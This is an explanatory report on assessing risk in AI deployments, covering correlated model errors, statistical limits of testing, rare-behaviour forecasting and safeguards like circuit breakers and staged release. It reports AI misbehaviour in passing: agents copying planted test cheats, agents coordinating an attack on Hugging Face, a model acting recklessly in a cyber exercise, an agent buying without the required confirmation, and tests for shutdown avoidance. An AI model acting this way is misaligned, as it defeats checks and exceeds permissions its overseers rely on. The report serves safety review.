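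These numbers come mostly from one model and one kind of task, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one model's good behavior doesn't guarantee the same from others by its developer. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

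Hammond and colleagues call this a network effect, and it can occur without any agreement between the agents. A reviewer should mark shared logs, code libraries and memories as connections, even if the agents never message each other. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected work from the shared record may also help, but nobody has tested that yet.

### Different models that make the same errors

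Buying models from several developers, or having one model check another, helps a company avoid correlated failure only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models from different companies. This supports the pattern Ross and colleagues saw among only seven trading models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the errors they shared.

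They also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is reasonable, because all the employers advertised the same job and some applicants were unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model misjudged would have had little chance of an interview elsewhere.

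AI models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the correlation formula for trading models, three forecasters with errors this correlated are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Software engineers met this problem long before AI. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program, which decided whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 AI-written versions on a million inputs, and two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected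 if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every version depended on.

Combining diverse versions still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from three versions, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed. But the gain can be smaller. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of 12 models in which voting among five programs brought less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

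The link between ability and shared errors may also depend on the task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that stronger models' coding failures overlapped less with those of other models, though even the least similar pair failed together more often than chance would predict. A reviewer can't assume that a new supplier or a better model will prevent shared errors, and needs to measure the overlap on the actual work.

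That measurement can guide the choice of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by measuring how well a file-compression program could shrink their answers together. Answers that compress well together share more structure. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for low overlap gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random. The improvement is modest, but the method needs only samples of each model's writing.

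### A chain from software flaws to bank withdrawals

On 31 August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the FSB's summary (2026), the letter warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes Bailey's call to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that Bailey also expected more software vulnerabilities and faster patching.

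In a hypothetical scenario, a software company releases an urgent patch on a Friday for a flaw that AI found in a database program. Ten banks use the program. Six of them install the patch overnight after an hour of testing instead of the usual week, because they fear that attackers will exploit the flaw. On Saturday morning the patched databases stop responding under heavy load, and account balances disappear from the six banks' apps.

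Customers' AI agents read about the outage and try to move deposits. They cannot withdraw money from the six banks whose payment systems are down, so the first withdrawals are from the four banks that waited to test the patch. The agents move money out of those four because they use the same database and might go down next.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI helps people find more software flaws, and companies release more patches | Partly recorded. Martin reports more patches from companies such as Microsoft, but no widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws |
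| Banks test urgent patches less | Plausible inference. The warnings concern faster patching, not a measured fall in testing |
| One faulty update disrupts several banks | Recorded in other circumstances, including the CrowdStrike outage |
| Customers' agents respond by moving deposits | Not recorded. Tests with false news show that some trading agents act on unconfirmed reports |
| Withdrawals spread to banks with no fault | Constructed for AI agents, though people have spread bank runs in this way |

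A failure in shared technology has already disrupted several financial firms at once. FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a Google Cloud failure in London that affected card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut and services at other financial institutions. It also describes a worst case from Britain's National Risk Register, in which a cyberattack destroys financial records and people lose confidence and withdraw their money en masse. That scenario involves an attack and does not depend on AI agents, so it supports only part of the chain.

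More patches would raise the risk even if each were as safe as before. Suppose, for illustration, that one urgent patch in 1,000 disrupts several banks. With 20 urgent patches a year, the chance of at least one disruption is about 2%, and with 200 it is about 18%. A disruption would lead to a bank run only if the later links in the chain also occurred.

Responsibility for testing the chain is split among several organisations. The software company tests the patch, each bank tests its own systems, and the makers of cash-management agents test whether the agents protect customers. Only someone with access to all of these organisations could test the whole chain.

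### What joint tests leave out

A joint test includes only the links its designers thought to include. The makers of the anti-theft device could have tested it with every model of rental car without putting one on a ferry. Similarly, a test of several OpenAI agents without the package service would not have revealed the message board they used before attacking Hugging Face.

A test that includes the right link can still miss a danger if the link carries only harmless content. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents in teams of 256 had access to an empty shared record, and only 2 of 159 cheated. A company that ran this test would have concluded that large teams were safe, because the danger became visible only when the record contained a cheat. Testers therefore need to send errors through each link, such as a false report, a late message or a bad example that another system has approved.

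Exercises among organisations have a similar limit when people only describe what they expect their systems to do, because an AI agent may do something else. In its 2024 cyber stress test, the Bank of England had firms supply data and attend workshops to discuss how they would respond to set scenarios. Such an exercise can reveal that several firms plan to rely on the same emergency supplier, which no firm could see alone. Running the actual agents in part of the exercise would test whether they behave as the firms expect.

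Reviewers can also look for links that nobody listed. They can compare the map with network logs and investigate any traffic between systems that the map shows as separate. They can switch off one service in a rehearsal and see what else stops working. Someone from outside the project can ask about places where the system will end up by accident, such as the deck of a ferry. When reviewers find a new link, they add it to the map and repeat the tests that assumed it was absent.

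## Estimating the risk that testing has not revealed

A reviewer may test a deployment both alone and alongside the systems it connects to and find no failures. But the tests can cover only a fraction of the combinations of conditions the deployment could meet in use. If the tests resemble real use, the reviewer can calculate how high the failure rate could still be. Situations outside the tests are harder to assess, and for those researchers have tried to learn from the pattern of past failures, from near misses and from expert forecasts.

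### What a clean record proves

Say a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The *rule of three* comes from finding the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

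p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, statisticians call 3/n the upper 95% limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above 5% with 95% confidence.

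If an AI system completes 100,000 tests without a failure, the limit on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If people then use the system a billion times, up to about 30,000 failures would be consistent with the test results, though the real number could be zero. To bring the limit down to 30 failures in a billion uses, testers would need 100 million tests without a failure.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, and warns that this assumes failures are independent. If failures are correlated, many can happen at once even if the average rate is unchanged. A bank could probably correct 30,000 wrong payments spread over a year, but the same number in one morning might force it to stop all payments. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The researchers tried three definitions,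 from harmful answers only to a broad one that included gibberish. A reviewer should choose the definition before seeing the results.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that treating the upper limit as a best estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a hospital's old alarm software fails once in 500 uses, and a new version has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. The new version's upper limit is 3 failures in 1,000 uses, which is worse than the old version's known rate of 2 in 1,000. A manager who compared those two figures would keep the old software, even though the new version is probably safer. The paper recommends using everything known about a system, including how similar systems have performed, and stating the uncertainty openly.

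### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three fails if the tests leave out something that happens in use. Suppose 99% of a billion uses resemble the tests and 1% are of a kind that nobody tested. The clean record puts no limit on failures in those 10 million uses. If one in 100 of them goes wrong, there will be 100,000 failures, more than three times the number the rule seemed to allow. Running more tests of the familiar kind would not reduce that number. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 before release, for example, left out the kind of cyber exercise in which the model later behaved recklessly.

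Repeating prompts can make a test record look stronger than it is. If testers run 100 prompts 1,000 times each, they have 100,000 results and know a lot about those 100 prompts. But they have sampled only 100 situations, so the upper limit on the share of situations that cause failures is 3/100, or 3%.

Testers can also miss failures that did occur. If an automatic checker notices only half of them, the chance of recording a failure on each test is p/2, and the upper limit on p doubles to 6/n. Anthropic's first search of old transcripts, for example, overlooked one of four break-ins. A reviewer can measure the miss rate by planting known failures among the results and counting how many the checker finds.

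### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

A system that has been in use for a while will usually have some failures on record, and a reviewer may want to know whether the next one will be of a kind already seen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed an estimate for this sort of problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures observed.

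Suppose a company has 200 incident reports, and 30 kinds of failure appear only once among them. The estimated chance that the next report will describe a new kind of failure is 30/200, or about 15%. To see why, pick one of the 200 reports at random and imagine that it arrived last. It would have described a new kind of failure only if no other report described the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 200. If the next report comes from the same source as the others, its chance of describing a new kind of failure should be about the same.

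The 15% is a share of reports, not of uses. If one use in 10,000 leads to a report, a billion uses will produce about 100,000 reports, and about 15,000 of those will describe kinds of failure that did not appear in the first 200. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious these new failures will be, since it counts a spelling mistake and a wiped database as one kind each.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the method into software testing by treating bugs as species that a tester discovers. The tester was a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software. The estimate therefore applies to those inputs, which may be very unlike what people do. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from users who try a program before its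 release.

The result, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In one of their simulations, a program had 20 equally common bugs and the developer had 25 reports. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in nearly half of the samples. A reviewer who needs a dependable limit should add a margin for sampling error.

#### How reporting distorts the estimate

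The formula depends on how often people report each kind of failure, so it is inaccurate when reports do not reflect what users experience. People often don't report a bug to a public list if someone else already has. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that most bugs in such lists appear once, however many users encountered them. If every bug appeared once, the estimate would be 100%, even for a program whose bugs were all well known.

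The way failures are reported can also make the estimate too low. Suppose staff must choose from a menu of ten known problems or tick "other". Every new kind of failure goes under "other", which soon has many reports. No category then has exactly one report, so the estimate falls to zero. People also can't report what they don't notice, and some victims of the 2026 AI break-ins learned of them only when the developer called. Records that a program collects automatically, such as crash logs, avoid some of these problems but include only events the program can detect.

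Small samples also make the estimate unstable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) discusses an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers fell into six groups, three of which contained only one answer, so the estimate was 3/15, or 20%. This was close to the assumed true value of 21%, but one more or one fewer single-answer group would have moved the estimate by almost 7 percentage points. The paper's correction pulls the estimate towards 50% when a large share of the observations are one-offs. In 360 experiments on artificial data and large collections of text, the correction helped mainly where samples were small and one-offs were common.

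### Forecasting from near misses

Good–Turing estimation requires failures to count, but a developer would rather have a warning before the first one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases such a warning on how close each test came to failing. A language model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the probability that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They estimate it by repeating the request many times or, for a specific answer, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

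The forecast works in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, q, of each request in a test set.
2. Convert each q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
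4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use, and read off the likely score of the worst one.

As an invented example, suppose the worst request in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the worst in a typical thousand has one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 at 10,000 requests and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 test requests once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

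Small risks can also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%. Jones and colleagues found cases in which the total risk was high even though no single request was likely to produce such instructions.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. But some forecasts were far off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler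 method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

The researchers also created system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and used multiple-choice questions to see which prompts led it to seek power or avoid being switched off. The forecasts were more accurate in this test, though multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do.

A factor of ten is a large error for most engineering purposes, but a forecast that far off can still help a developer decide which weaknesses to fix first. The more serious limitation is that the method assumes test requests and real requests come from the same source. In practice, attackers change their methods when one fails, and users find new purposes for a model. The method also draws its line through only ten points, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. The researchers checked forecasts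 for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They think the method would extend to billions of requests, but nobody has confirmed that the line stays straight that far.

#### Later work

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecast can fail when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. It proposes training the model so that a straight-line forecast fits the model's worst failures better. This could make the forecasts more useful, but only if the model behaves as predictably in use as it did in training.

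Other researchers have worked on measuring very small probabilities without millions of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling*, in which researchers steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and correct for the steering. If the copy gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an answer. Jones and colleagues had suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to get the elicitation probabilities they need. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also proposes using its estimates for individual requests in Jones and colleagues' forecast.

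*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that an importance sampling estimate can collapse if the steered copy rarely fails in the ways the original does. Suppose the original model leaks passwords in two ways and the steered copy uses only one of them. The researchers will see thousands of leaks and may think they have plenty of evidence, but their estimate will leave out the second kind of leak.

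### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Aviation authorities want the most critical equipment on airliners to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concluded that nobody could show that complex software meets such a standard.

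Their central calculation concerns a program that has run for T hours without failing, with no other evidence about it. The chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

T/(T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the testers would first need a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years. Other statistical methods give similar figures.

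Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults tend to show up early, so those that remain are rarer. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, so clean tests from before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired system.

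A developer's record can fill only part of the gap left by testing. If ten earlier products all met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one won't is 1/12, or about 8%. A mathematical proof can rule out some errors, but it applies to a written description of the software and its surroundings. The requirements for the Mars Polar Lander's software did not mention the false signal from its legs, so a proof that the software met them would not have saved the spacecraft. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them, though in Littlewood and Strigini's view it still can't support a claim of a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

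Very reliable software exists. US telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from running many switches over many years, and a reviewer has to decide on a new system before it has any such history.

AI testers can run many copies of a model at once, which aircraft engineers could not do with aircraft. A million copies would accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks. The follow-up article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that cheap computing allows much more testing, but says that doubt then shifts to whether the simulated world is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise every failure. If all the copies run in the same flawed simulation, every test can miss the same danger.

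They also deny setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, since evidence is much easier to gather for a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system than for the software behind air traffic control. Where the evidence falls short, they would rather authorities openly accept a less strict standard than claim a level of safety that nobody has demonstrated.

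### When the risk calculation is wrong

A safety report sometimes reaches a tiny probability by reasoning instead of testing. A developer might claim, for example, that three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, so all three fail together only once in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the case in which the argument is flawed:

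P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The result is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the calculated risk. In the developer's case, the flaw might be a power supply that all three safeguards share, so that they always fail together. Almost all the risk then comes from the possibility that someone overlooked the power supply.

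The chance that an AI safety report contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of medication doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These rates come from other fields, but it would be surprising if AI safety reports were hundreds of times more reliable.

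To find such flaws, the researchers suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculation separately. For the three safeguards, the multiplication is correct but the model wrongly treats the safeguards as independent, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the report.

Extra uncertainty is more likely to raise a very small risk estimate than to lower it. If the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, but it could be far higher. For moderate risks, extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the estimate as raise it, and the correction hardly matters. It might change 10% to 10.001%.

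Although any argument could be flawed, a second argument that independently reaches the same conclusion reduces the risk of error. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in 1 million. The gain is much smaller if two teams use the same data or ask the same AI model to check their work, because they may then make the same mistake.

The weakest part of the method is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. In the example, raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the answer from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000. A reviewer should therefore try several values and use the results to judge whether the original claim is believable, not as a new measurement.

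### How well experts have forecast AI risks

When neither testing nor calculation gives an answer, reviewers often ask experts. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey on AI and biological risk. The respondents were 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

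According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

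A newer test found the opposite error. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices were known, the institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median predictions by group.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
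| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be partly due to chance. Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests and overestimated how much that improvement would help people do laboratory work. A reviewer therefore can't correct expert forecasts by raising or lowering them all.

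Neither survey shows whether the forecasts of an epidemic were accurate. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, such epidemics would be more than 300 years apart on average, so a few years without one are almost no evidence either way. The respondents also disagreed widely, which a reviewer would hide by quoting only the median. In the newer survey the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents put the risk in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

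The newer survey also gives reason to doubt the *conditional* forecasts, in which people say how a future result would change their minds. The earlier specialists had said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had done so by the time of the newer survey, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two surveys asked different people and defined the disaster slightly differently, so this is only a hint that people may not revise their estimates as much as they expect to. After learning how little the novices had gained from AI, the respondents who answered again lowered their median to 0.2%.

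Reviewers can build a better record of forecasters' accuracy by asking them questions that will soon have answers. Before a trial of a new agent, for instance, each forecaster could predict how many serious errors the agent will make and how many of those the staff will catch. The results would show whose judgement deserves more weight on similar questions, but they would be weaker evidence of who can judge the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

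## Limiting damage when the cause was not foreseen

A reviewer can protect an AI deployment with safeguards that respond to the size, speed or cost of a failure, whatever caused it. Similarly, a household fuse cuts off the electricity when the current gets too high, whether the cause is a faulty kettle or a nail through a cable, so the electrician who fits it doesn't have to predict which will happen.

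Stopping a system helps most when people can repair the damage afterwards. A halted market can reopen, and a bank can often reverse a wrong payment, but nobody can recall a virus that is spreading or a missile that has hit an aircraft. In biology and military operations, a safeguard therefore has to act before the irreversible step, so it usually also delays some work that would have been harmless.

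### Fixed limits outside the model

A fixed limit caps what an agent can do, such as how much it can spend in a day. Separate software has to enforce the limit, because an instruction in the agent's prompt works only if the agent follows it. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* describes how a journalist's OpenAI agent was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. A prepaid card with $20 on it would have blocked the purchase.

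Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, suggests that banks and card networks could limit AI agents by registering the accounts they control, capping the value or number of their payments, and cutting off their access to money in an emergency. An agent that runs on computers in several countries may have no single off-switch, but most of its purchases still pass through a few payment companies. Agents could partly avoid these controls by using cryptocurrency.

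A spending limit also blocks unusual payments that someone urgently needs. A hospital's AI purchasing agent with a daily cap of $10,000 would need a person's approval to buy $40,000 of oxygen during a shortage. Capping each agent separately also doesn't limit what the agents spend in total, just as brokers' limits on separate accounts don't limit the total across those accounts.

Fixed limits suit finance best because money is easy to count. In simulations, hard limits on trading agents made crashes smaller. Fixed limits fail in biology when the hazard can reproduce. Even if a laboratory keeps only a tiny quantity of a virus, one infected worker could start an outbreak.

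### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers because a pause in trading gives buyers time to find out why prices are falling. The pause hurts anyone who needs to sell during it, such as a fund whose customers want their money back.

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' forum that the Bank's research could explore whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). These would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is already running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents cause herding. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, members of parliament had earlier criticised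 British regulators for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

A trading halt that applies to everyone works even if no one knows which traders are at fault. A switch that stopped only AI agents would require a register of them, and it would also stop the agents that were buying, not just those that were selling.

Circuit breakers fail in war. A country that automatically switched off its air defences after heavy losses would leave itself open to attack.

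#### China's four-day experiment

The thresholds of a trading halt matter as much as the halt itself. At the start of January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The index fell 7% on Monday 4 January and again on Thursday 7 January. Thursday's trading ended after only 13 minutes, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported that share prices had by then fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since 31 December. The authorities suspended the breaker that night.

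Suppose the index closes at 100 one day and falls to 95 the next morning, which triggers the 15-minute pause. Traders know that a further fall to 93 will close the market until the next day. Anyone who may need cash before then has a reason to sell as soon as trading resumes, and those sales push the index closer to that level. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reported that China's circuit breaker had caused a wave of selling, and that analysts thought its thresholds were too low and too close together. Breakers in the United States, South Korea and Japan, which typically had higher thresholds, had worked better. China's regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but accepted that it had done more harm than good.

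Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility. Researchers disagree about whether traders rush to sell as a halt approaches, which is known as the magnet effect, and some who examined price movements within the day found no sign of it. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so nobody can say how far they would have dropped without the circuit breaker.

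An AI trading agent can read an exchange's rules as easily as a person can, so anyone testing a circuit breaker in simulation should give the agents its thresholds and check whether they start selling earlier.

Other safeguards have backfired. Sagan found several that created new nuclear dangers, and the filters on commercial AI models delayed Hugging Face's investigators. A reviewer should examine a safeguard as carefully as the system it protects.

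### Release in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group of users, waits, and then extends it to more. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to a random 1% of its customers' machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes began almost at once, so even an hour's wait could have prevented most of the damage.

The first group has to be large enough to reveal the problem. By the rule of three, if a fault affects one computer in 1,000, the group needs about 3,000 computers to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Some failures also appear only above a certain number of users. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, for example, a first stage with 100 agents would probably have looked safe. A developer can allow for this by tracking how each measure, such as how far prices move when all the agents trade, changes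 from stage to stage.

The main drawback of a staged release is delay, which can be dangerous when the new version repairs a security flaw. Breeden warned that attackers can study a released patch to find the flaw it fixes, then use that flaw against anyone who has not installed the patch. The last group to receive the patch is exposed for longest. A software company might therefore allow hours between stages for an urgent repair and weeks for an ordinary change.

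Staged release works best for software, including cyber defences, because the supplier can stop after any stage. It fails for an organism that spreads between hosts, since releasing it in one place may amount to releasing it everywhere.

### Variety among suppliers and models

If all of a company's deployments use one model, a single bad update can disable them all. Adding a second supplier makes total failure less likely but partial failures more common. Suppose each supplier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious outage on any day, and that outages are independent. If a company divides its work equally between two suppliers instead of relying on one, its chance of losing at least half of that work on a given day rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000, but its chance of losing all of it falls from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million.

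The true benefit is usually smaller, because suppliers may share a cloud company and their models may make the same mistakes. Using two systems also costs money, because staff have to learn, test and update both, and it gives attackers two sets of flaws to try.

Using different kinds of systems works best in military warning, where officers used separate sensors to dismiss a false alarm in 1979. Variety helped little in the simulated market, where agents built on three different models all sold in response to the same headline. A company may gain more by pairing a language model with a different kind of system, such as a simple numerical rule, than by adding a second language model.

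### Fallback systems that people can still run

A fallback keeps the most important services going after the main system fails. It can be slower and simpler, like the paper forms a hospital uses when its computers are down.

Countries already have arrangements, such as deposit insurance, for banks that run out of money, and Breeden asked whether they need something similar for banks disabled by a cyberattack. One institution might take over another's basic functions. Regulators might also require important firms to keep a completely separate backup system, or to be able to rebuild quickly by reinstalling everything on empty computers ("bare metal"). Breeden raised these as questions, and none is yet a rule. The disconnected server that saved Maersk's network records shows the value of a separate backup.

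#### Ukraine's Power Banking programme

Breeden's precedent for one bank helping another's customers comes from Ukraine, where missile attacks were causing long power cuts. The National Bank of Ukraine's *NBU-Initiated Joint Banking Network POWER BANKING Has Been Created* describes how the central bank and all 14 of the country's systemically important banks set up a joint network in 2022, after more than a month of work. They equipped over 1,000 branches with their own power sources, backup communications, extra staff and better cash handling. During a blackout, any customer could withdraw cash or make payments at these branches. Customers could also withdraw more than usual from the cash machines of any bank in the network.

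According to the National Bank of Ukraine, the network later grew to about 2,400 branches, almost 55% of all bank branches operating outside occupied territory and combat areas. In October 2025 the northern city of Chernihiv suffered a blackout. Interfax-Ukraine's *All branches of Power Banking network operate in Chernihiv, Kyiv* (2025) quoted the central bank's governor as saying that all 33 of the network's branches there were working steadily.

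Power Banking is good evidence that competing banks can build a shared fallback quickly and keep it running. But it protects against power cuts, which leave a bank's records intact. If a cyberattack destroyed those records, another bank's branch could be open and have cash, but its staff might not know how much money a customer had. The banks could store protected copies of one another's account balances, or pay out small sums without checking balances. If a million affected customers could each withdraw $200 without a balance check, the banks would risk at most $200 million. A helping bank would also need different software from the bank it was helping, or the same fault might disable both.

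Fallbacks are expensive because they require equipment and extra staff that are idle most of the time. They work in banking, where people can count out cash and write receipts, but not in missile defence, where no crew could do the computer's calculations by hand in the seconds available.

### Why supervisors lose the skill to take over

A fallback that relies on people works only if those people can still do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation makes this unlikely. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers had automated the routine work and left operators to watch for trouble and take over when it came.

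Skills fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, an expert may overcorrect like a beginner. Emergencies also require more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

A person taking over also needs to know what the system is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. A supervisor responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

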